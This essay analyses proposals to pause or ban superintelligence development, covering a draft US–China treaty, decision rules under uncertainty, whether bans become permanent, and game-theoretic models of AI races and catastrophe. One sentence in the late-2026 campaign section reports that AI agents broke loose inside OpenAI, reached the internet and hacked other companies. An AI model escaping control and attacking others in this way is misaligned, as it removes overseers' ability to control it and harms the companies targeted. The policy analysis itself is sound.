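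Amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. A technical body can adjust the computing limits, but either country can veto its decisions. If the United States put the risk of a launch at 5%, China put it at 20%, and both accepted a break-even of 10%, China could keep the ban in place. The outcome would be the same as under maxmin with a range of 5–20%. If falling computing costs made the limits too loose, the less worried government could also block tighter ones.

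Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough, so they prefer a treaty that allows a long halt and lets leaders shorten it later. This option-value argument is sound only if leaders can shorten the halt, and the veto makes that harder.

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country may withdraw with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". During the notice period, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, attack them. Withdrawal therefore does not free a country from the ban. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left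 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear bomb.

The treaty may be more likely to collapse than to meet its conditions for ending. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between tolerating that danger and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Leaders would have to rely on intelligence about a rival, and might have to decide before anyone knew how to build the technology safely.

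### The campaign in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments were not worried enough to adopt their treaty. Campaigners can now also cite events from 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. Congressman Brad Sherman had held up Yudkowsky's book of the same title in the chamber in January. Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban, and Irving wants a pause now.

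The heads of AI companies have moved somewhat in the same direction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes the essay and doubts that the companies mean it, because they released more capable models soon afterwards. By early December Amodei had published a second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that it contains a five-part plan for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken on its own.

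A ban stops the development of superintelligence until somebody decides to lift it. If companies only slow down, they will eventually reach superintelligence unless somebody stops them, so a regulator who can't decide has in effect allowed it.

### Would a ban become permanent?

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably destroy the conditions for restarting. On this account, AI progress depends on cheaper computing, which improves slowly, and on a surge of investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would frighten investors away, and the money would be hard to bring back. The essay's evidence is a chart on which progress no longer looks exponential after an adjustment for investment, and a recent market scare.

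Both support the claim that less money would slow progress, but neither shows that progress would stop for good, and the essay's point about cheaper computing suggests that it wouldn't. If computing prices halve every three years, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $100 million in twenty years, which many governments and companies could afford without an investment boom. The argument therefore supports a fear of delaying the technology by decades, which matters a great deal to people alive now, but not a fear of losing it permanently.

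In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of not restarting development for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would be so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to put out a fire on your own body in case you never get warm again. She wrote these points very quickly, offers no historical evidence, and admits that she may be missing something. Her argument is stronger against the worry that people will forget the technology than against the worry that an institution will keep refusing to permit it.

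Temporary bans have sometimes been lifted and sometimes become permanent. In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments that combined genes from different species, and they resumed them the following year under safety rules. The United States suspended funding in 2014 for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then restored it in 2017. Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but it never restarted them, and it closed its last reactor in 2023. The nuclear powers paused their tests in 1958, resumed them in 1961, and banned tests above ground in a 1963 treaty that is still in force.

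The two research pauses ended once scientists or officials had agreed on rules for continuing the work. Germany's nuclear pause became permanent because the government decided to give up nuclear power. Four well-known cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that a ban is more likely to end if someone is preparing the rules that will replace it.

Proving that a system is safe is difficult, and computing power could also accumulate during a ban on AI, which was not a problem in these precedents. If the stock of chips doubled every two years, developers would have 32 times as much computing power after a decade, and capabilities might jump as soon as the authority allowed the chips to be used. Lifting the ban could then become more dangerous each year, even if safety research were going well.

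Some supporters of a ban would welcome a permanent one. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a decades-long global pause, during which people might "fortify" it so that it could continue indefinitely. But a very long ban might be impossible to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

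The worse a permanent ban would be, the more it matters that a pause might become permanent. Suppose a launch today has a 30% risk of catastrophe and a pause would cut this to 9%. If never building superintelligence is as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 23%. With the payoffs of the worked example, however, a launch at 30% risk is worth −2 and a permanent ban is worth 0, so the pause is better even if it is certain to last forever. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, while Grace thinks too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, so they would probably disagree about a pause even if they knew exactly how often bans become permanent.

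### When a rival may launch first

So far only one authority has been deciding. If it waits while another country builds superintelligence, waiting no longer protects it from catastrophe.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the worked example and any launch has a 30% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the authority's launch would prevent the rival's, and that a successful launch by the rival would leave the authority's country no better off than under the ban. Launching is worth −2. If the rival is certain to launch, waiting is worth −0.3 × 9 = −2.7, so the authority should launch first. If the rival launches with probability *q*, waiting is worth −2.7*q*, so the authority should wait unless *q* is above about 74%.

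If the authority knows only that the risk is between 1% and 30%, and knows nothing about *q*, maxmin and minimax regret swap their usual roles. Under maxmin, it assumes the highest risk and a rival who is certain to launch, so it launches, because −2 is better than −2.7. Under minimax regret, the most it could lose by launching is 2, which happens if the risk is 30% and the rival would have held back. The most it could lose by waiting is 0.99, so it waits. (Plain maximin can't decide, since extinction is possible under both options.)

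### Why states might keep a joint pause

A real rival's decision would depend partly on what the authority does, and Roussel and colleagues' model of two states includes this dependence. If a state races and wins, both states face a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk if the state still wins, but makes winning less likely.

Their formulas give evenly matched states a 50% chance each of a safe win if both pause, assuming that the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under the same assumptions, a state that breaks the pause raises its chance of a safe win to about 70% but creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. It gains from breaking the pause only if it considers a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

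Pausing alone is much less attractive. If the rival is racing, a state that also races has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing reduces its chance of a safe win to 18% but lowers the risk only to about 12%, because the rival usually wins. A state would pause alone only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win was good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by copying the other, so they may both pause or both race depending on whether they trust each other.

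| Assumptions for evenly matched states | Loss at which a joint pause is stable | Loss at which a state pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage reduced by 30%, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Suppose one of the two states is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy. If the loss is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the prize, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

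Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing polls, expert statements and international summits. This evidence shows growing alarm, but not whether a government thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as victory is good, or nine times as bad. They also assume in their model that whoever wins after pausing has a perfectly safe system. The model can explain why states might keep a temporary pause, but not how they would know when to end it.

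### Why catastrophe might not deter a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about two rivals close to deploying human-level or stronger AI. The first to deploy pays the cost of doing so and, if the system is safe, takes the prize. If it isn't safe, both suffer the same catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a rival goes first or second, so it cancels out when the rival compares the two options.

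Suppose deploying lowers a rival's payoff by 0.1, a catastrophe lowers each rival's payoff by 9, the risk of catastrophe is 30% and the winner takes the whole prize. Going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than about 0.14, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 4. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a rival in it deploys even though it expects to lose. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, only the upper limit of the range would change, rising to about 39.

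This gets worse when a government believes it is the more careful developer. If it thinks its own system has a 30% risk and its rival's has a 40% risk, going first appears to spare it an expected loss of 0.9. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

The two papers disagree mainly because Tan leaves out the option in which neither side deploys. He explains that his model describes a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas earlier models describe the choice before a race begins. This amounts to setting *q* at 100% in the previous example. Roussel and colleagues let each state's restraint affect the other's choice. They also make the risk depend on who wins, so the size of the catastrophe matters even when the rival is racing.

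Both results can therefore be correct, and an authority would need to know which situation it was in. If it had good evidence that a rival was about to launch a system as dangerous as its own, a higher estimate of the damage would give it no reason to hold back. But if the rival might agree to stop, the higher estimate would make an agreement easier to keep.

In all the models, sharing the benefits reduces the pressure to race. In the last example, by Tan's formula, the second-place country would have to receive about 49% of the benefits before competition stopped causing premature launches. He is less optimistic about inspections alone. They could reduce the pressure while neither rival was close to deployment, but once inspectors reported that one was nearly ready, the other might rush to deploy an unsafe system. The draft treaty relies heavily on inspections, though it is also meant to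 stop development well before anyone gets that close.

### One country's restraint

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A worldwide ban could give researchers decades. The case for one country's pause therefore depends on what researchers can learn in a few months, or on whether the pause persuades other countries to join.

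Alexander treats a global pause as the best plan and a pause by leading companies as a backup. If a global pause fails, safety-minded companies would stop just short of superintelligence, use their lead to study very advanced systems, and launch just before a less careful rival overtook them. He opposes companies stopping alone now, regardless of what rivals do, because they would lose the lead that the backup plan needs. The backup pause would end when a rival was about to overtake them, even if the research had failed.

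Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a company stops research on making AI more capable, moves those staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. This could help estimate *q*. With a 30% risk, the authority in the earlier example should keep waiting if the chance of a rival launch is below 74%, and a trial pause might show whether the chance is above or below that figure.

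The result would be difficult to judge because a rival might slow down for its own reasons or promise to follow later. Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. A company could reduce this ambiguity by announcing in advance which rivals must stop and by what date.
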